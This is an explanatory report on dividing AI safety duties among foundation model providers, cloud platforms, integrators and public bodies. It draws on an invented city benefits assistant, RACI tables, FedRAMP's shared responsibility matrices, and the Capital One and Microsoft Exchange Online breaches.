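# Dividing safety duties between foundation model providers and public-sector deployers

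## The parties, the duties and what a responsibility matrix does

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that one company trains and many other organisations build on. Government bodies rarely train their own. They buy services that run on another organisation's model, often through a cloud company and a software contractor, and use them to answer the public's questions, read case files or draft letters. These services can fail in ways that hurt people, so someone has to test them before use, monitor them in use and deal with their failures. Who should do each job, and who should answer for it, depends on contracts, the law and who is able to do the work, and these often point to different parties.

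### Four parties and one benefits assistant

In an invented but ordinary case, a city wants an assistant on its website to answer residents' questions about benefits and pre-screen claims. The assistant asks about income, rent and household, then sorts the claim as likely eligible, likely ineligible or in need of a caseworker. The city is the public deployer, a government body that uses an AI system in its work or offers one to the public. It buys the assistant from an integrator, which builds an application on a model by adding instructions, documents and filters. The integrator here is a firm, but it can also be an in-house team. It has no model of its own, so it uses one from a foundation model provider ("provider"). It accesses the model through a platform, the cloud service that hosts the model and serves its answers.

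A single question can involve the provider, the platform, the integrator and the city. Suppose a resident writes that she lost her job last week and asks whether she can get help with the rent. The integrator's software adds standing instructions and a few passages from the city's rulebook and sends it all to the platform. The platform runs the provider's model on it and returns an answer, which the integrator's filter checks before the resident reads it under the city's crest. Perhaps none of the four organisations has seen everything that shaped the answer. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the standing instructions known as system prompts, points out that each organisation in such a chain can add its own prompts but can see only those.

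Similar services already exist. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that some US states are rolling out AI-assisted chatbots for questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Daily Press reported in *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that Michigan uses AI to help staff read benefit case files. The state agency says eligibility staff remain responsible for every case decision.

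### Evaluation, monitoring and incidents

Evaluation means testing a model or application against stated criteria, before use or after a change. For the benefits assistant, the criteria are whether an answer is right under this city's rules and whether the pre-screen sorts claims as a trained caseworker would. The provider's tests provide little evidence about either. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Testers evaluate a model built for one task by counting its errors on held-back data with known outcomes. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so testers measure broad abilities like reasoning, usually with custom-built question sets, and the link from those scores to a particular real task is "often quite tenuous". The assistant does have a definite task, and the city could test the pre-screen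 on its years of decided claims. These claims are the best test material any party in the chain has, but the city may have no staff who can use them.

Monitoring means watching a system in use for errors, misuse and changes in behaviour. Here the signals would be split among four parties. The platform records traffic and outages, the integrator keeps the conversation logs, and the city receives complaints and sees which appeals succeed. The provider might notice the same fault among other customers. All four could miss a slow rise in the number of people wrongly discouraged from claiming, because people who give up do not appeal.

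Incident duties are detecting a harmful failure, containing it, reporting it and putting it right. Suppose a new model version starts wrongly telling part-time workers that they cannot claim benefits. The city can take the assistant offline and the integrator can rewrite the assistant's instructions, but restoring the old model version requires both the platform and the provider. The city must reopen the lost claims because no one else in the chain can award a benefit, and it needs the integrator's logs to find those affected.

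### The RACI table

A responsibility matrix lists duties in rows and parties in columns and shows who does what. Cloud companies have long used such tables to divide security work with their customers. The best-known form, RACI, comes from project management. In the definitions of the UK's Department for Transport, the *responsible* deliver the work, the *accountable* answer for its completion and sign it off, the *consulted* give input in a two-way conversation, and the *informed* receive updates, one way. A common rule, which Temple University's *What RACI Stands For* (2025) includes, is that each task has exactly one accountable party. Three rows for the benefits assistant might look like this:

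| Duty | Provider | Platform | Integrator | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the pre-screen on past claims, before launch and after each model change | C | I | R | A |
| Read a weekly sample of conversations for wrong answers | – | – | R | A |
| Restore the previous model version after a fault | A | R | C | I |

The table is useful because, without the middle row, the integrator could assume that the city would hear about wrong answers through complaints, while the city assumed that its vendor was checking. But the top row works only if somebody tells the integrator that the model has changed, and no row assigns that duty. The bottom row also makes the provider accountable to a city with which it may have no contract.

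That difficulty hardly arises inside one organisation, because the accountable person has a boss. The NSW Government's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024) gives agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales ready-made responsibility tables in which every role is internal: executives, managers, product owners, users and "everyone". Vendors appear only as something to evaluate. Managers are accountable for that evaluation, product owners do it, and the "consulted" cell is blank. Executives are accountable for ensuring that riskier systems have incident response plans, and that row doesn't include suppliers either. Everyone is accountable for reporting unethical or unsafe uses, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that each task has one accountable person. The tables are a sensible guide to duties within an agency, but they leave open what a supplier owes the agency.

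A letter in a cell of the matrix assigns work but does not by itself assign blame. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), which examines 16 sets of ethical guidelines, distinguishes forward-looking responsibility, where people can identify who is in charge, from backward-looking responsibility, where they can identify and sanction whoever behaved badly. An "R" (responsible) assigns the forward-looking kind. An "A" (accountable) is supposed to assign both, but it does so only if somebody can demand an explanation and impose a consequence.

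Legal liability is a separate matter, which courts and regulators settle under contracts and statutes. Some statutes, like the EU AI Act, define their own legal roles. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives an example from data protection law. AI service providers typically describe themselves in their service agreements as mere "processors" who act on the customer's instructions. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts outweigh such labels, but this only helps once someone brings a case or opens an investigation. So in the benefits example, the integrator may have skipped the test, the newspapers may blame the city, and a judge may later find that neither of them bears the loss under the contract.

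### Who should get which duty

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, gives an explicit rule for filling in the cells. The rule is based on each organisation's information, capability and opportunity to develop capability. An organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has enough of these "for constructive action", or substantially more than others in the chain. Because opportunity counts, a city that could hire a tester cannot excuse itself on the grounds that it has no tester.

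Under the profile, model developers should run the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. They should also identify foreseeable misuse, take precautions against it, and tell others what they need to know about risks and incidents, including near misses. Downstream developers and deployers should establish the context of use and manage the risks specific to it. They should also use the information they receive from upstream, ask for more where they need it, and report serious faults upstream when these could affect other customers. An integrator that substantially extends the model, for instance by training it further on the city's letters, should consider the developer's tasks too, since fine-tuned models often have capabilities that the base model lacks.

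The rule gives the table's top row two holders, because the city has the claims data, the integrator has the software and the engineers, and each has enough to act on. That is acceptable for a rule about who should act, but RACI requires a single "A". Somebody has to use the rule to find the candidates and then choose one.

When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for views on AI accountability, some commenters wanted it to rest on developers, who make the critical early decisions and know things about the model that nobody else does. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on operators, whose choices matter most for the effect on society. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) supports making both accountable. It says developers should pass information about intended uses down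 the chain, and deployers should pass information about refinements and actual impacts back up. It leaves the allocation of responsibility to be elaborated "elsewhere".

### Many hands

The Berkeley rule relies on each organisation to judge its own means. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) offers some evidence of how people make that judgement, drawn from interviews with 27 AI practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects. The practitioners readily acknowledged possible harms but almost always thought that someone else in the supply chain should deal with them. One man who had assembled translation demos from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because others had built it, and he placed the "final responsibility" with the client who would deploy the service. Further down the chain,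 where a client's use is easy to see, a technical lead at a virtual-reality firm with defence customers was glad to have program managers between him and the users.

The finding rests on participants' beliefs rather than recorded incidents, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. It still poses a difficulty for the rule, because people who sincerely think a harm is beyond their capability will decline the duty. A task formally assigned to two parties may then be done by neither.

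The older name for this is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts that she also described three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and software firms owning a product while denying liability for it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has since changed. The contributors once belonged mostly to one organisation, which could answer as a whole. In an algorithmic supply chain they belong to several organisations, each of which controls its own component, and typically no one controls the whole chain.

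Their main addition is the "accountability horizon", the point in the supply chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those firms deal with. The provider does not know the city's benefit rules, and the city does not know how the provider trained and tested the model. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so they conclude that in many cases no one can make one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the body at the end of the chain may not know about a risk: a supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when the components are combined. The paper calls the integrator a "deployer" and the public body a "user". In the benefits assistant, a provider's instruction to be careful with legal advice and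 an integrator's instruction to keep answers short could together make the assistant leave out the right to appeal. Each instruction would pass its own review, and no row in the table covers the combination.

Unequal bargaining power makes this worse. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers typically offer standard take-it-or-leave-it contracts, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim liability for the consequences of its use. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records along the chain make it difficult even to find the party that can repair a fault.

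Cobbe and colleagues' argument seems to be only a limited objection to dividing duties. It is conceptual, and they offer no concrete remedy. They accept that the horizon can move, for instance if providers must check who their customers are and what they intend, but they object that such measures reach only one or two steps. That is still much of a four-party chain. With a reach of two steps, the integrator could see as far as the provider, and the city would fall one step short.

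Widder and Nafus set out three ways forward. The first, which is close to a responsibility matrix, is to accept the division of labour and spell out more clearly what belongs to each role. They expect this to be easy to adopt but to miss serious harms that fall outside every role. The second is for organisations to strengthen the links between roles through contract terms and harder questions from customers. The third is to give up modular development and build slowly with the people affected. A city that rents a finished model has mostly ruled out the third option, but it can still ask hard questions.

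### When the customer is a public body

A city usually keeps its statutory duties when it buys in a service, whereas a private firm that buys a faulty chatbot can often limit what it owes its customers, who can also go elsewhere. In England, the Local Government Act 1974 allows the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman to treat a contractor's actions as the council's own (Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, *Manual for Councils*). Michael King, as Ombudsman, told a parliamentary committee that "councils can outsource their services, but not the responsibility for them" (Sharman, 2018, *Ombudsman warns councils not to outsource responsibility*). In an earlier case, a trust badly handled a review of a young man's care package on behalf of Somerset council, and the Ombudsman found the council at fault (Local Government Ombudsman, *Councils reminded they can contract out services*).

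USDA, the US agriculture department, which oversees food aid, requires states to notify it when they rely substantially more on automated systems for work that their merit-system staff used to do. The Australian Government's *Accountability* advises agencies to keep the agency or the relevant official responsible for any decision that involves AI. It also covers what the official needs to know to oversee the system, such as its capacities and limitations and how it reaches a conclusion. The integrator and the provider hold much of that information, so the city depends on them to perform its duty.

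If the assistant wrongly tells the resident that she has no claim, she cannot go to a competing city hall, so competition will not correct the error. She depends on the city's own checks, on a complaint or appeal that she may not know she can make, and on someone being required to answer it.

### Four questions for any case

The same four questions can therefore be put to a payroll system, a cloud breach or a chatbot:

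1. What did the parties write down? A duty may stand in a contract, a statute or a table, or nowhere.
2. Who had the means to do the duty? Means include access to the system, skilled people, and the power to stop or change it. For the benefits assistant, the city has the past claims and the provider has the model.
3. What evidence crossed the boundary? Assurance evidence is any document or test result by which one party shows another that it has done a duty. The integrator's statement that it tested the pre-screen is weak evidence. The error counts, with the claims behind them, are much stronger.
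4. Who answered when it failed? That covers who explained the failure and who paid for it, and also who put things right for the people it hurt. The answer may be a party that had no means of preventing it.

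## How FedRAMP divides cloud security between vendor and agency

Cloud computing is a good first case for these questions because vendors write down the division of security work item by item, some publish it, and the law requires US federal agencies to work with it.

### Security "of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out computing from its data centres. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security into security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. AWS handles security of the cloud, which means protecting the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that splits one physical machine among several customers. The customer handles security in the cloud, which covers its data, who may log in, and how it sets up whatever it runs there.

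A customer's security duties depend on what it rents. On a rented server, the customer installs security updates for the operating system, maintains all the software that runs on it and sets the firewall. With managed storage, Amazon runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages only its data, encryption options and permissions. The main levels of service are called infrastructure, platform and software "as a service", and the customer has less to operate at each successive level. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs shared services for the US government, therefore advises agencies in *Cloud Security* to work out their duties from the level they have bought.

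GSA also runs cloud.gov, a platform where other agencies host their applications. It runs on Amazon's servers, so GSA is the vendor and Amazon is its supplier. According to the *Cloud.gov Shared Responsibility Model*, the division of duties depends on how an agency packages its application. If the agency uses a standard "buildpack", a ready-made package with the programming language its application needs, cloud.gov patches the language and the agency maintains its own code. The agency must still rebuild its application at least monthly to receive the patches. An agency that uses a custom buildpack must also patch the language itself. If it uses a Docker container, which bundles an application with its own operating system files, it must keep those files up to date as well.

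A developer chooses between these with one option on the command that uploads the application. An agency can easily take on a new duty by accident, since nobody has to amend a contract or ask the security team.

### FedRAMP and its matrix

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for US federal use, so that a vendor goes through one security assessment and every agency can reuse the results. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* states that law and White House policy both require agencies to follow its process. Its current legal basis is the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which Congress passed at the end of 2022 (FedRAMP, *Updating to 2026 Rules*). Chat services built on foundation models go through the same programme, and FedRAMP began giving some of them priority, starting with OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise (FedRAMP, 2025).

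FedRAMP uses controls, which are safeguards written as requirements, from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control has a code. AU-12, for example, is the twelfth control in the "Audit and Accountability" family. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists 56 controls and sub-controls in that family, though even the strictest certification does not require all of them. Many controls leave details, such as how often someone must review the logs, for FedRAMP or the organisation to specify. A service must meet more controls if a breach could do more harm. The counts below are for the Moderate level, where the harm could be serious but not catastrophic.

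The vendor writes a system security plan that describes how it meets each control. FedRAMP's template for the plan has an appendix for the Customer Responsibility Matrix, which lists what the customer must do for each control. Cloud.gov calls its version a RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed) matrix, but its public summary has just one column for the platform and one for the customer, without marking those four roles. An "accountable" column would add little, because an agency official has to accept the risk of the whole system however the matrix divides the duties.

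### How a control becomes inherited, shared or the customer's own

An inherited control is a safeguard that the customer leaves entirely to the vendor, such as the guards and locks at a data centre. The vendor describes the control in its security plan and marks it as inheritable. Under FedRAMP's template, an outside assessor must then confirm that customers can inherit it. If they can do so only in a particular use, the vendor must describe that use and the assessor must check the control for it. The agency then marks the control "INH" in its own security plan and refers to the vendor's documents. According to the *Cloud.gov FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process*, the agency does not have to retest inherited controls each year, because cloud.gov's own monitoring covers them.

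If a control is solely the customer's responsibility, the agency must implement, document and test it on its own. AWS gives the example of a customer that has to keep data within particular security zones.

When Amazon calls a duty "shared", it means that Amazon and the customer each have a separate job, not one joint job that each may leave to the other. Amazon patches the infrastructure, and the customer patches its own operating system and applications. Each trains its own staff. The vendor has to document its part so the agency can see what remains.

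Vendors inherit controls too. Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work, gets part of its physical protection from AWS and passes it on to agencies. FedRAMP allows this only if the supplier's service is also authorised. Otherwise the vendor remains fully responsible for the control, even if another company does the work. FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* also says an agency should understand and monitor the supplier's package where it affects the agency's use. In principle, an agency can therefore check both its vendor and the vendor's supplier, which is more than most customers of an AI service can do.

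### Two controls, cell by cell

One control on audit logs and one on incident reporting show how the cells work in practice. For incident reporting, comparing Atlassian with Procore's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which covers construction management software for government, is more useful than reading either alone.

| Control | Service | Vendor's cell | Customer's cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-12, generating audit records | cloud.gov | Platform events | Application logging |
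| AU-2(a), identifying events the system can log | Atlassian | Provides logs of app and administrator activity | Monitor deletions, access, changes to data and permissions, and administrator activity |
| IR-6, reporting incidents | Atlassian | Inherited, with the rest of the incident family | None |
| IR-6, reporting incidents | Procore | Report to FedRAMP, the agency's authorising official and affected customers within an hour of confirming | Report suspected incidents to Procore; federal customers also report to the government's cybersecurity agency |

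AU-12 requires a system to be able to record chosen types of event, to let named staff choose those types, and to produce the records. Cloud.gov and the agency divide this duty by layer. Cloud.gov logs only what happens on the platform underneath the agency's application, so if a caseworker opens a claimant's file in that application, the agency's own code has to record it.

The catalogue treats reading event records as a separate control, AU-6, from recording the events. Atlassian's page has no row for AU-6, so someone looking for the duty by that code would miss it. The page instead lists log monitoring as the customer's responsibility under AU-2(a), which in the catalogue covers only identifying the events a system can log.

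The incident rows differ more. Procore says customers must report incidents to an email address, and that it will send follow-up reports at 24 hours, 3 days and 30 days. Atlassian lists "None" for the customer, but its own rows on user accounts require customers to monitor account use, set up processes for reporting incidents, and disable within an hour the account of anyone who poses a significant risk. Atlassian's page condenses a longer matrix that customers have to request, which may explain the inconsistency.

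Cloud.gov also divides incident response by layer, keeping a plan for the platform while each agency needs one for its application. *Application Incident Response & Contingency Planning* asks an agency that finds an incident to email the time, the affected resources and any relevant logs. An agency that has not set up application logging will have few logs to send.

### How many controls fall to each side

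Cloud.gov's guide to authorisation lists 323 controls at the Moderate level. The platform handles about 155 alone and shares another 98 with the agency, which handles the remaining 70 or so. The agency therefore has some work to do on about 168 controls, just over half.

The number is much lower for finished software. Esri's published matrix for ArcGIS Online, its mapping service, has about 60 customer entries covering 35 controls, roughly a ninth of the same total. Atlassian lists customer duties in 4 of the 18 control families and "None" for the other 14.

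These counts are rough. The cloud.gov guide also puts the proportion of controls that are inherited or shared at about 60 per cent, but 155 and 98 add up to 78 per cent of 323. An older cloud.gov page, *FedRAMP Authorized*, gives 155 as the number of controls that are "fully or partially inheritable", out of 261.

Vendors also seem to disagree about what counts as a customer duty. Esri lists eleven customer entries on training and training records and Atlassian lists none, though agencies using either product presumably have staff to train. Esri and Procore both assign CA-6, the control on authorising a system, to the customer. Atlassian lists "None" for the whole control family that includes CA-6, which cannot be literally right, since only the agency can authorise its own system. A short list of customer duties is therefore weak evidence that the customer has little to do.

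### What the 2026 rules leave with each party

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced a new rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, on 25 June. It opened a new certification route, 20x, to vendors generally. The older route, Rev5, will close to new applicants in June 2027, but FedRAMP will keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028.

Before an agency uses a system, a senior official signs an authorisation to operate, a letter accepting the risk of running it. FedRAMP's *Using a FedRAMP Certified Cloud Service* tells agencies to authorise their own system, with the vendor's service as an external part of it, and never to write such a letter for the service itself. An agency that runs a claims system on cloud.gov, for example, authorises the claims system. Its official accepts the risk of that particular use, including the data, the settings, the connections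 to other systems and the controls the agency operates, so two agencies could reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same certified service.

FedRAMP's *The Shared Responsibility Model* states that the programme does not determine whether a vendor is "secure enough" for government use. FedRAMP writes the rules, grants and revokes certifications, runs secure channels for sharing the evidence and does a minimum of continuous monitoring. It has no contracts with vendors and no legal power to enforce anything. If a vendor refuses to fix a problem, the only penalty FedRAMP can impose is to revoke the vendor's certification.

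Vendors are entirely responsible for the accuracy and completeness of what they submit, and FedRAMP refers signs of false statements to the Department of Justice. Vendors also pay for certification, including the assessor's fees, and must keep supplying evidence afterwards.

The agency's list is the longest. It has to:

- classify its information and choose the controls it needs
- review the vendor's package and decide whether the service suits its purpose
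- configure the service securely and connect it to its own logging and incident response
- authorise its system before use and notify FedRAMP
- monitor both its own controls and the vendor's service

Under FedRAMP (2026), agencies "must" review the vendor's configuration guide and set the relevant options, but only "should" read the vendor's ongoing reports.

An agency may ask for more by contract, such as monthly reports where the rules require quarterly ones, but it may not keep those reports exclusive, because other agencies need to know about the same flaws. It can always ask the vendor to clarify something, but it may not demand extra security information unless its head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. This limit spares vendors from answering the same questionnaire for every agency, but it also means that an agency with an unusual concern needs senior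 approval before it can insist on an answer.

Incident reporting has fallen well short of the written duty. FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures* required vendors to report incidents to FedRAMP and to every agency customer within an hour of identifying them. FedRAMP's *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, a proposal to replace them, acknowledges that most certified vendors rarely notify FedRAMP of an incident. It attributes this to earlier wording that was broad and often unclear, and says that FedRAMP had not consistently enforced it.

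FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* sets new deadlines for reporting incidents, based on the vendor's certification class and the incident's likely effect on agencies. A vendor at the Moderate level must send its first report within an hour for the three most serious grades of incident, 24 hours for the next grade and one business day for the mildest. At the High level, the deadline for the three most serious grades is 15 minutes. A vendor that doesn't promptly grade an incident must treat it as the most serious kind. The rules become binding on already certified vendors on 1 January 2027, with grace periods after that.

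An incident is reportable only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If the benefits assistant gave residents wrong advice without leaking or altering any data, that would probably not be reportable.

### Conditions for a working matrix

FedRAMP's matrix uses a common catalogue of requirements. IR-6 means the same thing at Atlassian and at Procore, so a reader can see that their cells differ. Outside such a scheme, customers and vendors divide duties in a cloud incident contract by contract. The Carnegie Endowment's *Incident Handling Procedures* (2022) found no uniform template or widely accepted standard for doing so.

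An outside assessor checks the vendor's side by comparing the vendor's documents with the rules, and then the running service with the documents. A customer is better off with this check than with the vendor's word alone, even though the vendor hires and pays the assessor. FedRAMP tries to limit this conflict of interest by using only assessors it has recognised, and by requiring them to keep "enough distance to challenge the provider's claims" and to report disagreements plainly.

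Safeguards also have to keep doing the same job when the software is updated. Cloud services change constantly, and under the 2026 rules vendors can generally release changes without asking an agency first, while the agency monitors how the vendor manages them. This is tolerable because an update normally doesn't alter what a safeguard does. After a patch, for example, an access log should still record who opened which file. A foundation model is harder to treat this way. A new version could change the benefits assistant's answers even if every setting stayed the same, and the city's inherited controls wouldn't show the change.

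Finally, the customer's duties must be checkable. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires a vendor's package to include instructions for obtaining and using the vendor's guide to secure settings. Many of the settings are exact. Atlassian's customers, for instance, must make users log in again after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes of inactivity, which an auditor can quickly check. But no setting can make an AI chat service's answer about housing benefit correct. FedRAMP's criteria for giving such services priority include single sign-on, access control and data separation, but not whether the answers are right.

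Even a good table fails if messages don't reach vendors. In 2025 a FedRAMP message about an emergency security directive systematically failed to reach them because of poorly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP now tests every quarter whether vendors respond to its messages. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services responded to the July test and 10 did not, even after repeated emails and appeals through their agency customers. It named the ten and gave them until early August to produce a plan or lose their certification.

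### Unread matrices

A common objection is that customers do not read their matrix. Robert Teague's *CMMC and the Shared Responsibility in the Cloud* (2025) reports that many small and mid-sized US defence contractors don't review theirs. He suggests the matrix may be buried in vendor documents, too technical or overlooked, and says some contractors often assume their cloud vendor has covered everything. Teague works for Redspin, a firm that assesses such contractors and sells them help, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. He gives no figures, and the contractors fall under a defence programme separate from FedRAMP.

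The evidence about agencies is better because it rests on findings by auditors with no commercial interest, though it concerns monitoring rather than reading. FedRAMP says it commonly sees inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, fault agencies for not properly monitoring their cloud services. FedRAMP doesn't say how many agencies they faulted, so the size of the problem is unclear, but it seems safe to conclude that listing duties in the customer's column does not ensure that agencies perform them.

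Access may be part of the trouble. An agency has to request cloud.gov's full package and typically waits three to five business days for approval. The process is a small obstacle for a security team but probably a larger one for a developer about to switch to a Docker container.

Even an agency that reads the matrix carefully can be misled if the matrix is wrong. In its *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021), cloud.gov changed the inheritance status of nine controls. The old version had listed three of them as partly inheritable when customers could not inherit them at all. One was penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An agency relying on the old matrix would have expected cloud.gov to do some of that testing for it.

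## Two cloud breaches: Capital One and Microsoft Exchange Online

A party can do its own part badly even when the matrix is correct and everyone has read it. Capital One, a US bank, did so in 2019 as a customer of Amazon's AWS, and Microsoft did in 2023 as a vendor. The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the 2023 breach before Microsoft did.

### Capital One's firewall

In July 2019 Capital One announced that an intruder had copied data about people who had applied for its credit cards. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada (Insurance Journal, 2020). Most of the data was details such as names, addresses, incomes and credit scores. According to the complaint in *Edmondson et al v. Capital One Financial Corporation et al*, one of the lawsuits that followed, the data also included about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000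 bank account numbers.

The intruder, a former AWS employee, got in through what GeekWire described as a misconfigured web application firewall, a filter between an application and the internet. Under AWS's division of duties, Capital One was responsible for setting up that firewall. The intruder could make the firewall pass a request to an internal AWS service that gives servers temporary credentials, then use those credentials to read the bank's stored files. According to the complaint summarised in *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach*, encryption did not protect the files because an AWS credential automatically decrypts any data it has permission to read.

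The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020, payable to the US Treasury. The OCC (2020) said it imposed the fine because the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving to the cloud and had been slow to correct the problems.

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) gives more detail. Its findings, which Capital One neither admitted nor denied, don't mention Amazon. According to the findings, the failures began in about 2015, four years before the theft. The bank lacked adequate network security, controls against data loss and procedures for dealing with alerts. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses and did not effectively report others. When they raised concerns, the board sometimes failed to hold managers to account.

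The order required the bank to write an inventory of its cloud controls and a plan for testing them, which suggests it had no complete list of the safeguards it was supposed to be running. The bank also had to send its examiner a risk assessment before any major technology change. The OCC later released the bank from the order, as American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach* reported.

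People affected by the breach did sue Amazon as well as Capital One. They filed more than 60 lawsuits, which ended up before one federal court in Virginia. Both companies asked the judge to dismiss the case. In September 2020 he rejected most of their arguments, even though Amazon's relationship with the plaintiffs was indirect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020). Mealey's (2020) reported that claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and breach of contract could proceed in part or in full. The plaintiffs later argued that Amazon had a duty to take reasonable care of their information, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021).

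No court decided whether it did. Amazon asked for a ruling in its favour without a trial, but the parties settled after the judge heard the arguments and before any ruling. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) approved a $190 million fund for about 98 million Americans. This was less than two dollars each, though anyone with documented losses could claim up to $25,000. The order does not specify how much, if anything, Amazon paid. Capital One made the promises to change security practices.

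Courts are still working out how far people can pursue a cloud vendor for a breach of its customer's data. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that a federal judge let parents and students pursue negligence and consumer protection claims against Snowflake, a cloud company. Criminals had stolen the data of at least 165 organisations from Snowflake, including the Los Angeles school district. The ruling means only that the claims were good enough to continue.

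### A default that made the mistake easy

One of the Capital One lawsuits claimed that Amazon knew about the weakness and "did nothing to fix it", according to GeekWire. Whether the customer should have held the duty is a separate question from Amazon's legal liability.

There is a good case that Capital One was the right party to manage its firewall and file permissions. It wrote its own firewall rules and decided which files each server could read, and Amazon could not know which requests the bank considered legitimate. The bank also had engineers, auditors and a large budget, so it clearly qualified under the Berkeley guidance, which assigns tasks by information and capability.

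But Amazon had designed the service that gave out the credentials. By default, the service answered a simple request from the server, even if an outsider had relayed it through a faulty firewall. Amazon could make such firewall mistakes much less harmful for all customers at once, while each customer had to avoid them separately. Amazon could also more easily see which mistakes customers kept making.

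In November 2019, four months after the bank's announcement, Amazon released a second version of the service. It requires software to obtain a session token first, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls are much less likely to relay. But the old version stayed available, so customers had to know about the new one and require it. Switching everyone over in 2019 would have broken software that relied on the old version, so caution was reasonable. But even new types of server did not use only the new version by default until mid-2024, nearly five years later.

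It seems right that Capital One had to configure its firewall and that its regulator punished it for failing to. But the customer's column in a responsibility matrix covers only how the customer uses the settings it receives. Choosing safe defaults is a separate duty that only the vendor can carry out, and a matrix can easily omit it. The benefits assistant would have defaults too, such as whether conversation logging starts on or off.

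### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government body of officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents. It gathered evidence from 20 organisations for this review.

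When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, the company's identity system issues a token signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and lets the holder in, so anyone who has the key can make tokens in other people's names. The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after an outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for aging keys.

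The key should have worked only on consumer email, but a separate flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens made it work on business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw let the hackers open essentially any Exchange Online account.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. It listed eight technical safeguards that would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. Each was already in use at one or more major cloud companies. Customers could not have replaced the key or repaired the token check themselves. The FBI told one victim, Congressman Don Bacon, that he had done nothing wrong.

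FedRAMP had not caught the problem either. The board found that the government's security requirements did not consistently include sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. An agency could have checked every row of its matrix and still not known that the key was seven years old.

Microsoft's account of the cause was also unreliable. In September 2023 it said in a blog post that the hackers had most probably found the key in a "crash dump", a file that a system saves when it fails. It soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the board so in November. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. The board rejected Microsoft's argument that the errors were "not material", because customers who believe a vendor has found the cause will misjudge their own risk. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still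 did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, and it lacked the logs to find out.

### The logs that only some customers had

The State Department's security team spotted unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023. The next day it saw several alerts from a rule it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which used a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed. Staff had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes and set the rule to flag any others. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days to discover that someone was forging tokens.

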